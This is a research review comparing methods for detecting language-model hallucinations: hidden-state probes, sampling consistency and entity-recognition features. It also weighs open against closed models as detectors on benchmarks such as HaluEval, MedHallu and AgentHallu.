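Earlier research had described three stages in how a model recalls a fact. The early layers build up information about the subject, the middle layers carry it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each stage in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Associated hallucinations depended on the same stages as correct answers, while unassociated ones depended on them much less.

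Part of this result was bound to appear, because the researchers had already sorted the errors by attention from the name. They acknowledge this and treat the first and last stages as independent evidence. They also compared hidden states (the activations for one position in the text at one layer) at the person's name. These were about as strong for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% weaker for unassociated ones in the middle layers.

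The difference was larger at the end of the prompt. By layer 25 of Llama 3, the hidden states for unassociated hallucinations had an average similarity of about 0.5 to one another, compared with about 0.2 among associated hallucinations and among correct answers. When the name contributes little information, the hidden states mostly reflect the wording the prompts share, so they resemble one another. The hidden states for associated hallucinations overlapped with those for correct answers.

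#### How detectors score on each kind

The researchers then tested several detectors on correct answers mixed with one kind of hallucination at a time. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 (0.5 is random guessing). The pattern was the same for Mistral.

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
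| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Page views contain no information about the model's answer, yet they separated guesses from correct answers nearly as well as the hidden states did. A high AUROC on a test full of obscure people is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises falsehood.

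At a cut-off of 0.5, the best detector in the table caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations, with a false-alarm rate of about 8%. At the same cut-off, it caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers.

Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. After learning to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations, Llama 3 refused 82% of new prompts of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated hallucinations instead, it still refused only 33% of new prompts that led to them.

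How much this matters depends on what people ask about. For questions about the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama 3's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated hallucinations. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 34% and 14%. Cheang and colleagues conclude that associated hallucinations may be a substantial share of the errors users see, because users often ask about well-known subjects. But even for the most-viewed people, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common.

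The study is good evidence that these detectors respond mainly to missing knowledge. It doesn't show that a model can't reject its associated hallucinations, because the researchers never asked the models to judge their own answers, which they list as a limitation. A model that places Obama's birth in Chicago might still answer "no" if asked in a new conversation whether he was born there. GPT-4 did something similar in the study of snowballed hallucinations, when it corrected its own claim about John P. Hale's college.

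### What a probe learns

The studies that Cheang and colleagues dispute read correctness from a model's hidden states, usually with a probe. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as follows:

1. They asked the model questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and saved its replies.
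2. They compared each reply with the known answer and labeled it 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. They recorded the hidden state h at one layer and one word of each reply.
4. They fitted a list of weights w and a constant b so that p = σ(w · h + b) came as close as possible to the labels. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the reply is right.
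5. They chose the layer that worked best on one set of questions and measured the AUROC on another.

Training a probe does not change the model's parameters, and the labels come from outside the model. A successful probe therefore shows that the model's hidden states contain useful information, but not that the model uses it when answering. A probe also uses any feature that separates right replies from wrong ones, including signs that the subject is obscure.

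Probes worked best at the words that state the answer. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.71 at the end of the reply and 0.85 at the answer ("Hartford" in the example). Asking the model for P(True) gave 0.66. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the AUROC was 0.81 at the end of the reply, 0.83 at the answer and 0.73 for P(True). On this evidence, a model's hidden states contain more information about its errors than its own P(True) estimates do.

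But the probes already did well at the end of the question, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. The model has not written an answer by then, so the probe can only be predicting whether the answer is likely to be right. Much of what the probe detects at "Hartford" may therefore be a general sign that the model can answer the question. The improvement from 0.76 to 0.85 for Mistral, and from 0.77 to 0.83 for Llama, is better evidence of a signal about the answer itself.

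Two other studies probed models on the question alone. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarisation and translation. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted with 84.3% average accuracy whether the model would hallucinate. When asked whether it could respond accurately, the model almost always said yes. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that probes could separate known from unknown questions with more than 85% accuracy in most of its tests on five open chat models.

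Both studies made the task easier by removing unclear cases. Ji and colleagues kept an example only when three automatic measures of answer quality agreed, and Liang and colleagues labeled answers only if their scores were in the top or bottom 35%. The wording of a question can also reveal its difficulty. More fundamentally, a probe that is never given an answer cannot tell a true answer from a false one, so the results fit the missing-knowledge view at least as well as the optimistic one.

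#### Choosing between answers to the same question

Orgad and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result is harder to explain as missing knowledge. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick the one most likely to be right. All 30 answer the same question, so a general sign of ignorance can't favour one over another. Yet the probe's choices were more accurate than the model's usual answers. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model mostly gave a wrong answer or wavered between a right and a wrong one.

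This is the best evidence from hidden states that models contain information about which answer is true. It applies only when the right answer appears at least once among the samples. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a remedy for hallucinations.

They also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model would make. Depending on the model, the probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions to which it gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The probes predicted the pattern of a model's answers, not whether a particular answer was correct. The gap still fits the account of Cheang and colleagues, since confidently repeated errors were much harder to predict than confusion.

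### Testing probes on new tasks and languages

If hidden states contained a general signal of truth, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this across ten datasets, and most results were better than chance. But the probabilities the model gave its own words usually worked as well, without any probe. Probes beat those probabilities mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Ji and colleagues found that a probe trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering.

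*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested how well a hallucination detector transfers between English and Arabic in six open models. It used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, which was designed around common misconceptions, and their Arabic translations. The detector was a small neural network. Its inputs were the changes in hidden states and attention from layer to layer and the probabilities of the generated words. The table shows its AUROC on the Arabic questions.

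| Model | Detector trained on Arabic | Detector trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The detector transferred fully for Phi-4-mini and did worse than chance for Silma. Performance also depended on the direction of transfer. For Aya, the AUROC on English questions was 0.83 after training on English but 0.57 after training on Arabic. Changing datasets within Arabic sometimes did no harm. For Aya, a detector trained on the translated questions scored 0.86 on a second Arabic dataset, while one trained on that dataset itself scored 0.80.

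Poor transfer suggests that a detector has learned something specific to its training data, but it doesn't rule out a signal of truth that the model represents differently in each language. The results within one language fit the missing-knowledge view somewhat poorly. On that view, errors based on common misconceptions should be associated hallucinations, which should be nearly undetectable, but the detectors scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on the English questions. Alansari and colleagues did not sort the errors by kind, so some may have been ordinary guesses.

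#### Judging finished claims without a search

In another test, models check claims instead of answering questions. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, gave models claims such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", without the question or conversation that produced them. The claims came from people, templates and several language models. The researchers compared 18 checking methods on nine datasets, using three small open models.

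Their own method, INTRA, takes a weighted average of the hidden states across the words of a claim. A probe at each layer turns this average into a probability that the claim is true, and a formula combines the probabilities from the middle third of the layers. The researchers trained INTRA on claims from only one of the nine datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an average AUROC of 0.777. Having the model reason in words and give a verdict scored 0.747, or 0.777 with web search results added. Averaged over all three models, though, INTRA scored 0.733 and the verbal method with web search scored 0.775.

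This goes beyond self-detection, because the checking model did not produce most of the claims. It shows that a detector can work on a statement the model did not have to recall, which a simple failure of recall during answering cannot explain. A defender of the missing-knowledge view could reply that the method measures how closely a model associates the parts of a claim. "Zürich" is strongly associated with "Switzerland" and weakly with "Brazil", so association would often give the right verdict. Deciding between the two explanations would require many false claims whose parts are closely associated, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, and the study doesn't report results for such claims separately.

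### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Some of the most direct evidence for the missing-knowledge view comes from research on how models come to decline a question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Anthropic, examined the company's closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous person.

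According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude declines to answer by default, as if the subject were unfamiliar. A name such as "Michael Jordan" activates features for known entities, which suppress this default, and the model then answers.

This arrangement works when the model knows both the name and the fact in question, or neither. It can fail when the model recognises the name but doesn't know the fact, because the refusal depends on whether the name is familiar. For example, a question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, may suppress the refusal even if Claude has not learned the detail the user wants. Nothing then prevents Claude from writing a plausible answer.

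Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open models, mainly Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a hidden state down into a few features from a very large set. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

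Across all four subjects, some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature for unknown entities responded to "Turquoise Submarine" as a Beatles song, while the corresponding feature for known entities responded to "Yellow Submarine". The feature for unknown entities also responded to "Michael Joordan", so a spelling mistake might lead a model to decline a question it could have answered.

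The researchers changed the activations to test whether these features affected the model's behaviour. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made the model decline almost every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Blocking this feature greatly reduced refusals. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the feature for known entities.

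These experiments show that the features help cause refusals. But strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, and the effects were generally weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the pretrained version of Gemma but influenced the chat version, which suggests that post-training uses a distinction the model had already learned.

A model recognises a name before it writes an answer, so this recognition cannot be a check on whether the answer is true. Ferrando and colleagues also found other features that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict wrong answers. They caution that recognising entities does not imply any wider self-knowledge.

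### Errors that a model makes every time

Repeated sampling also has trouble with confident errors. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time. The probability that ten independent samples all give that answer is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. When they do, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a fact that the model always gets right. Taking 100 samples would give a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but it would not show that the most common answer is false.

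Raising the temperature does not reliably fix this, because it can make correct answers vary as well as wrong ones. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that consistency-based detection became much worse at temperatures above 1.

Their own method compares hidden states instead of written answers. The model answers a question ten times, and the researchers take the hidden state of each answer's last word from a middle layer. They then calculate how widely these ten hidden states are spread:

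EigenScore = (1/K) Σ log λᵢ

K is the number of answers, and the eigenvalues λᵢ measure the spread of the hidden states in different directions. When the answers agree, most eigenvalues are close to zero, so the score is low, as it is for semantic entropy. Unlike a probe, the score needs no labeled examples.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the model answered without a supplied document, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.765 for LLaMA 7B and 0.782 for LLaMA 13B. Comparing the wording of the answers gave 0.738 and 0.749. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the model's word probabilities did slightly better than EigenScore. The hidden states therefore helped on some questions, but the method still depends on the answers differing from one another.

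Chen and colleagues recognised that methods of this kind miss errors that a model makes consistently. To expose these errors, they limited the most extreme activations as the model answered, which tends to reduce its overconfidence. This raised EigenScore's AUROC from 0.759 to 0.765 for LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions, and the largest gain for any method they tested was 1.8 percentage points. The adjustment is useful, but such small gains suggest that it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

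### What each side concedes

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Cheang and colleagues accept that detectors work well on unassociated hallucinations, which were the large majority of errors in their study. Their best detector also did better than chance on associated hallucinations, so these do not overlap completely with correct answers. Orgad and colleagues reject the idea of a single, universal signal of truth and advise caution in using a probe on tasks it was not trained for.

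The main disagreement is about confident errors on familiar subjects. If a model has stored the right fact alongside the misleading association, a separate question may bring out that fact, as the optimists expect. Asking the same model again is unlikely to help if it has learned only the false association. A direct test would collect associated hallucinations, mix them with true statements about equally familiar subjects, and ask the model to judge each one in a new conversation. None of the hidden-state studies described here ran this test.

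Nearly all of these studies also used open models, most with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters, because outsiders can't probe closed ones. The work on Claude is an exception because Anthropic's researchers could examine their own model. Outside researchers can't check whether a closed model's confident errors resemble its correct answers internally.

It is therefore uncertain how well these findings apply to the leading closed models. A larger model may have fewer gaps in its knowledge, so associated hallucinations could make up more of its remaining errors. In Llama 3, they made up about 1% of errors on the least-viewed people and about 29% on the most-viewed. A larger model may also be more likely to have stored the correct fact, which would make these hallucinations easier to reject on a second look.

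## The case that closed models are the better detectors

The case for closed models is mainly about the best ones, so it can hold even if some open models beat some closed ones. Companies with very large budgets keep their best models private, and those models tend to have learned more facts and to follow instructions more reliably than open ones. If spotting a falsehood takes both knowledge and careful judgment, the best closed models should be the best at it. From 2023 to late 2026, a closed model came first in most tests that included both kinds.

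The claim goes back to *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether six closed and five open models could tell if a text contained hallucinations. The closed models did better on average in all four tasks. *HaluEval* mainly stressed how badly most of the models did, but a 2024 successor, *HaluEval 2.0*, restated the results as a gap between open and closed models.

### How ChatGPT wrote the false statements

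HaluEval contains 35,000 items. For 30,000 of them, Li and colleagues took correct texts from three existing datasets and had ChatGPT write a false version of each. These are split equally among answers to factual questions, replies in conversations about subjects such as films, and summaries of news articles. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the correct answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's false answer is "Labour Party".

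ChatGPT produced each false answer in two stages:

1. It received the question, the right answer, some background facts and a list of ways to go wrong, with examples. An answer could contradict the facts, misread the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that the facts did not support. ChatGPT wrote one false answer after reading all the instructions at once, and another after receiving them bit by bit in a conversation.
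2. In a separate prompt, it chose the better of the two false answers. The examples in this prompt showed a right answer winning over a wrong one, which steered ChatGPT towards the falsehood that looked most like the truth.

The replies and summaries went through the same two stages, with other lists of errors.

Some of the results are not falsehoods in the ordinary sense. In question answering, 5,102 of the 10,000 false answers came from the instruction to be too general or too specific. "A road in Kentucky" would be an unhelpful answer to a question about a particular highway, but it could still be true. In one summarization example, the article is about a neglected pet chameleon that had to be put down. The "hallucinated" summary says the chameleon was put down after its owners abandoned and neglected it, which goes only slightly beyond the article.

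The other 5,000 items are ChatGPT's replies to ordinary requests, such as one for the oldest photo of a cat. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 52,000 requests three times each and kept the 5,000 whose answers differed most, as the most likely to contain hallucinations. Three people then judged each reply by majority vote, counting it as hallucinated if it contained anything false, unverifiable or irrelevant. They found 977 such replies, or 19.5%. ChatGPT's error rate in ordinary use was probably lower, because the researchers had picked the requests it answered least consistently.

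### What the eleven models had to judge

For each of the 30,000 generated items, the researchers chose the correct or the false version at random, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Each prompt listed several kinds of error, with examples of the right verdict, and told the model to answer "Yes" or "No". The information available to the model depended on the task:

- In question answering, it saw only the question and the answer, so it had to rely on internal knowledge.
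- In dialogue, it saw the conversation so far and the next reply. This also takes mostly internal knowledge, although an earlier remark may give a clue.
- In summarisation, it saw the whole article beside the summary, so this task tests careful reading.
- The paper does not print the prompt for general replies. Judging them mostly takes internal knowledge, but a model could spot an irrelevant reply without any.

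The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The group averages are calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | Access | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation | General replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Closed | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 79.44 |
| Claude 2 | Closed | 69.78 | 64.73 | 57.75 | 75.00 |
| Claude | Closed | 67.60 | 64.83 | 53.76 | 73.88 |
| Davinci002 | Closed | 60.05 | 60.81 | 47.77 | 80.42 |
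| Davinci003 | Closed | 49.65 | 68.37 | 48.07 | 80.40 |
| GPT-3 | Closed | 49.21 | 50.02 | 51.23 | 72.72 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Open | 49.60 | 43.99 | 49.55 | 20.46 |
| ChatGLM 7B | Open | 47.93 | 44.41 | 48.57 | 30.92 |
| Falcon 7B | Open | 39.66 | 29.08 | 42.71 | 18.98 |
| Vicuna 7B | Open | 60.34 | 46.35 | 45.62 | 19.48 |
| Alpaca 7B | Open | 6.68 | 17.55 | 20.63 | 9.54 |
| Average, closed | | 59.8 | 63.5 | 52.9 | 77.0 |
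| Average, open | | 40.8 | 36.3 | 41.4 | 19.9 |

The closed models led by 57 points on general replies, 27 in dialogue, 19 in question answering and 11 in summarisation. The 57-point gap is questionable, because a model that labelled every general reply as hallucinated would score 19.5%.

Scores for open and closed models overlap on question answering, the clearest test of internal knowledge. Vicuna, an open model, beat three of the six closed ones. Llama 2-Chat (49.60%) and the closed GPT-3 (49.21%) did no better than guessing. Without Alpaca, the average gap between the two groups shrinks from 19 to 10 points.

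Li and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning and alignment with human preferences had made OpenAI's models better at recognising hallucinations. The question-answering scores only partly support this. They rose from 49.21% for GPT-3 to 60.05% for Davinci002, fell to 49.65% for Davinci003, and rose again to 62.59% for ChatGPT.

All five open models in the test had about 7 billion parameters. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT and Claude were better hallucination detectors than small open chat models in 2023, but it doesn't show how a larger open model would have done.

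### Giving ChatGPT facts, reasoning or a correct answer

The researchers also tried three ways to improve ChatGPT's verdicts. They gave it relevant facts from Wikipedia, asked it to write out its reasoning, or showed it a correct and a false version together and asked which was right. The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy in percent.

| Help given | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation | General replies |
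|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 86.22 |
| Supplied facts | 76.83 | 73.80 | – | 90.73 |
| Written reasoning | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 | 86.50 |
| Correct version alongside | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 | – |

Giving ChatGPT facts raised its accuracy at judging answers to questions by 14 points, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from missing knowledge. Even with the facts, it misjudged 23% of the answers. The facts helped much less in dialogue.

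In the study by Li and colleagues, reasoning slightly lowered ChatGPT's accuracy in question answering. It clearly helped the same model, called GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the later study by Kadotani and colleagues. Each false sentence in that study had one wrong detail, which reasoning may help to isolate. An answer that is merely too general gives the model less to check.

ChatGPT was worse at comparing two versions than at judging one, and in question answering and summarisation its comparisons were no better than chance. This may be partly because ChatGPT had already picked these falsehoods as the more convincing ones.

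The results for general replies need some caution because ChatGPT's accuracy without help is 86.22% in this experiment but 79.44% in the main comparison. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the improvement from supplied facts. The researchers also gave this help only to ChatGPT, so the experiment does not show whether open models would have gained as much.

The published analysis of ChatGPT's misses has a similar problem. It attributes 3,106 missed summaries to a type of error for which the paper lists only 2,614 examples. According to the paper, these summaries were factually correct but did not follow from the article. If most of the misses were of this type, ChatGPT's low score in summarisation is a poor measure of its ability to recognise false statements.

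### Newer models, with the evidence supplied

More recent tests include stronger models from both groups, but several of these tests give the detector most of the information it needs. *Halluverse-M³* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) started with correct answers to questions and correct summaries of conversations. GPT-4o then changed each text by swapping a name, altering a relation such as the order of events, or adding an unsupported statement. Native speakers of English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish checked the results.

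The models then saw the original and the edited text and had to name the type of error. The table shows their accuracy in English. Guessing among the three types would be right about 33% of the time.

| Model | Access | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 88.6% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 85.2% | 76.1% |
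| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Open | 82.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 82.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 79.5% | 70.3% |
| PaLM 2 | Closed | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | Open | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open | 75.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 68.5% | 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 65.5% | 56.1% |

The four best models are closed, but their lead is much smaller than in HaluEval. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that the gap is narrower in question answering than in summarisation. That is true of the best closed and open models, since GPT-4o beat DeepSeek-V2.5 by 5.8 points in question answering and 6.7 in summarisation. However, the group averages differed by 9.7 points in both tasks.

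The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which comes from a different company, led DeepSeek-V2.5 by only about three points. Because the models were always shown the correct text, they could identify the error without knowing anything about the subject. The test therefore provides evidence about how well models compare texts, but little about how well they detect their own hallucinations.

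#### Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

The gap was much wider in *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 693 logs of AI agents at work. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a search engine. Of the logs, 443 ended in a wrong but plausible answer. Models judged whether each log contained a hallucination and, if so, named the step where the agent first went wrong.

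Closed models found the faulty step in 35.9% of cases on average and open models in 10.9%, according to the paper's text, though the scores for the individual closed models average 35.7%. Picking a step at random would succeed 8.7% of the time. On the simpler question of whether a log contained a hallucination, closed models averaged an F1 of 65.7 and open models 45.8, while random answers scored 48.5.

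Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at finding the step, with 41.1%, and the best open model, Qwen3-32B, reached 21.2%. Part of the gap between the averages reflects the choice of models, since all five closed models date from 2025 and five of the eight open ones date from 2024. The three open models from 2025 averaged 18.4%, still only about half the closed average.

In the main test, the models read the whole log at once. When Liu and colleagues instead showed the log one step at a time and asked after each step whether an error had occurred, all three models they tried found the faulty step more often.

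| Model | Access | Whole log at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 32.7% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 19.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 21.2% | 31.2% |

All three models improved when they read the log in stages. GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 halved, from about 14 points to 7, while its lead over Qwen3-32B did not change. This suggests that at least one open model could recognise many of the errors but had trouble locating them in a long text. Reading in stages used roughly two to three times as much text for all three models.

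*AgentHallu* tests how well a model reads agent logs more than how well it recalls facts. Recall can help, because in some of the logs the agent is answering a factual question. But the logs also contain search results, calculations and tool outputs, and many of the errors in them are bad plans or misused tools.

#### Errors in mathematics papers

The most recent comparison is in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a new family of open models. In one of its tests, MathErrataBench, models look for known errors in mathematics papers. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them. The best open model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%, and Kimi K3, another large open model, found 48.8%. GPT-6 Astra alone found 555 distinct errors, while six open models together found 526.

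This strongly supports the claim about leaders, but behind GPT-6 Astra the two groups were close together. GPT-5.6 Sol found 54.1% of the errors, Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 found 51.9%, all within three points of GLM-5.3. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is also closed, found only 21.6%. These percentages measure only recall, not false alarms. A mathematics paper contains much of what a reader needs to check it, so the test depends more on reasoning than on remembered facts.

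### Newer tests without documents

Tests that withhold documents come closer to self-detection, and their results differ on the gap between open and closed models. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 medical questions based on research papers. An open model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote a false answer to each. The researchers preferred false answers that fooled at least one of three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how well various models told the false answers from the correct ones, with and without the relevant text from the source paper. The table shows the F1 scores of six of these models.

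| Model | Access | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Open | 0.619 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.607 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 0.553 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open | 0.515 | 0.838 |

GPT-4o led the best open model by about 12 points without the text and by 2.5 points with it. This narrowing would be expected if GPT-4o's main advantage were greater medical knowledge. Its lead over Qwen2.5-14B was also larger on the false answers that all three filtering models had failed to detect than on those that only one had missed.

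Without the text, only GPT-4o had an F1 above 0.667, which is what a detector would get by flagging every answer if half of them were false. When Pandit and colleagues allowed "not sure" as a verdict, GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on 34% of the answers and Qwen2.5-14B on 28%. On the answers they judged, GPT-4o led by only about three points, though the two models may have judged different answers.

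GPT-4o mini did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-14B, but the comparison is unfair to GPT-4o mini because the researchers preferred falsehoods that had fooled it or one of the other two filtering models. Qwen2.5-14B was not used as a filter. *MedHallu* also shares a weakness with HaluEval, because 76% of its false answers misinterpret the question. One example answers a question about vitamin C and survival from sepsis by describing what vitamin C does in the body. The answer is entirely true, so the model has to detect that it is irrelevant.

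Open models detected scientific errors as well as closed ones did in one test. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) took 1,001 popular answers from a science forum on Reddit and had the open model Gemma 2 27B reverse a statement or replace a term, for example "DNA" with "RNA". People checked that each altered answer was plausible but wrong. Models then judged answers without reference text.

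| Model | Access | Judging one answer | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 71% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 67% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 65% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 62% | 59% |

An open model came first in both columns. Gemma 3 may have had an advantage because an earlier model in the same family wrote the errors, but Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4o on single answers without that benefit. However, GPT-4o had the highest average, 54% to Gemma 3 27B's 52%, over all five tasks, which also included finding and correcting the error. Most of these models did worse at choosing between two versions than at judging one, as ChatGPT did in HaluEval. Each altered answer contains a definite scientific error, so *ReFACT* tests knowledge of facts more cleanly than *MedHallu* does. Its weakness is that it includes only two closed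 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The widest recent gap without documents is between Gemini3.1-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the test by Qiu and colleagues, but those models were released more than a year apart. Neither *MedHallu* nor *ReFACT* includes an open model with more than 70 billion parameters, while the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have 743 billion and 2.8 trillion. None of the three studies compares the leading closed models with open models of that size on remembered facts, which is the comparison that would matter most today.

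Large open models have come very close to closed ones on a related task. In *ProfBench* (2025), models judged answers to questions that require professional knowledge. The best judges were closed, but among models that did not reason first, the open Kimi-K2 was 0.2% behind, and among those that did, the open GPT-OSS-120B was 1.5% behind.

HaluEval is still in use. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) included it among 46 tests for more than 120 open and closed models. GPT-5 ranked first overall, but that ranking also covers areas such as privacy and code security, so it is poor evidence about hallucination detection. The platform's description of the test, QCRI's *HaluEval*, lists only question answering, dialogue and summarisation, and leaves out the general replies, which produced the widest gap in 2023.

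Most of the models in these tests judge text that another model wrote, so all the tests are limited as evidence about self-detection. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) uses a more suitable design, in which four open models and the closed GPT-4.1 each rate their confidence in their own answers.

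## How far answer bias and unreadable replies produce the gap

HaluEval's widest gap between closed and open models, 57 points on general replies, may have little to do with recognising hallucinations. Li and colleagues counted 977 of the 5,000 replies as hallucinated, so a program that always answered "Yes, this is hallucinated" would be right 19.54% of the time, and one that always answered "No" would be right 80.46%. Several models scored almost exactly the same as one of these programs.

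| Judge | Access | Accuracy | Correct verdicts out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | – | 80.46% | 4,023 |
| Davinci002 | Closed | 80.42% | 4,021 |
| Davinci003 | Closed | 80.40% | 4,020 |
| ChatGPT | Closed | 79.44% | 3,972 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Open | 20.46% | 1,023 |
| Always "Yes" | – | 19.54% | 977 |
| Vicuna 7B | Open | 19.48% | 974 |
| Falcon 7B | Open | 18.98% | 949 |

No closed model beat the program that always answers "No". The counts assume that the researchers scored all 5,000 replies. They do not say so outright, but all eleven scores in their main comparison are multiples of 0.02 points, the value of one reply in 5,000.

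The low scores are easier to interpret than the high ones. Unless Llama 2-Chat did worse than guessing, it must have flagged at least 98% of the replies that contained no hallucination. Vicuna's score fits a model that answered "Yes" nearly every time. ChatGPT's score fits a model that answered "No" to almost everything, but it also fits a fairly useful detector that caught half of the hallucinated replies and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. Davinci002 and Davinci003 more likely answered "No" nearly every time, since both scored within three replies of what a model would get by always answering "No".

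ChatGPT's unexplained second score on general replies, 86.22%, suggests that it could distinguish some hallucinated replies from the rest, because neither a constant answer nor guessing should score above 80.46%. But that experiment may have used a different set of replies. ChatGPT's score there with supplied facts, 90.73%, can't be a share of 5,000 replies because it isn't a multiple of 0.02 points.

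All of this is inferred from published totals. Comparing each model's verdicts with the human labels would settle the question by showing how many hallucinated replies and how many sound ones each model flagged.

### Scores below chance

In HaluEval's other three tasks, about half the items are false, so giving the same answer every time scores about 50%. Alpaca scored 6.68% in question answering. If all its replies had been clear verdicts, about 93% would have been wrong, and reversing them would have made it by far the best detector in the test.

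It is much more likely that most of Alpaca's replies contained no readable "Yes" or "No" and that the scoring program counted them as wrong. Li and colleagues do not describe this step, but if they had left out unreadable replies, Alpaca should have scored close to 50%. If its readable verdicts were right half the time, only about 13% of its replies were readable. Under the same assumption, Falcon's score of 29.08% in dialogue implies that about 42% of its replies there were unreadable.

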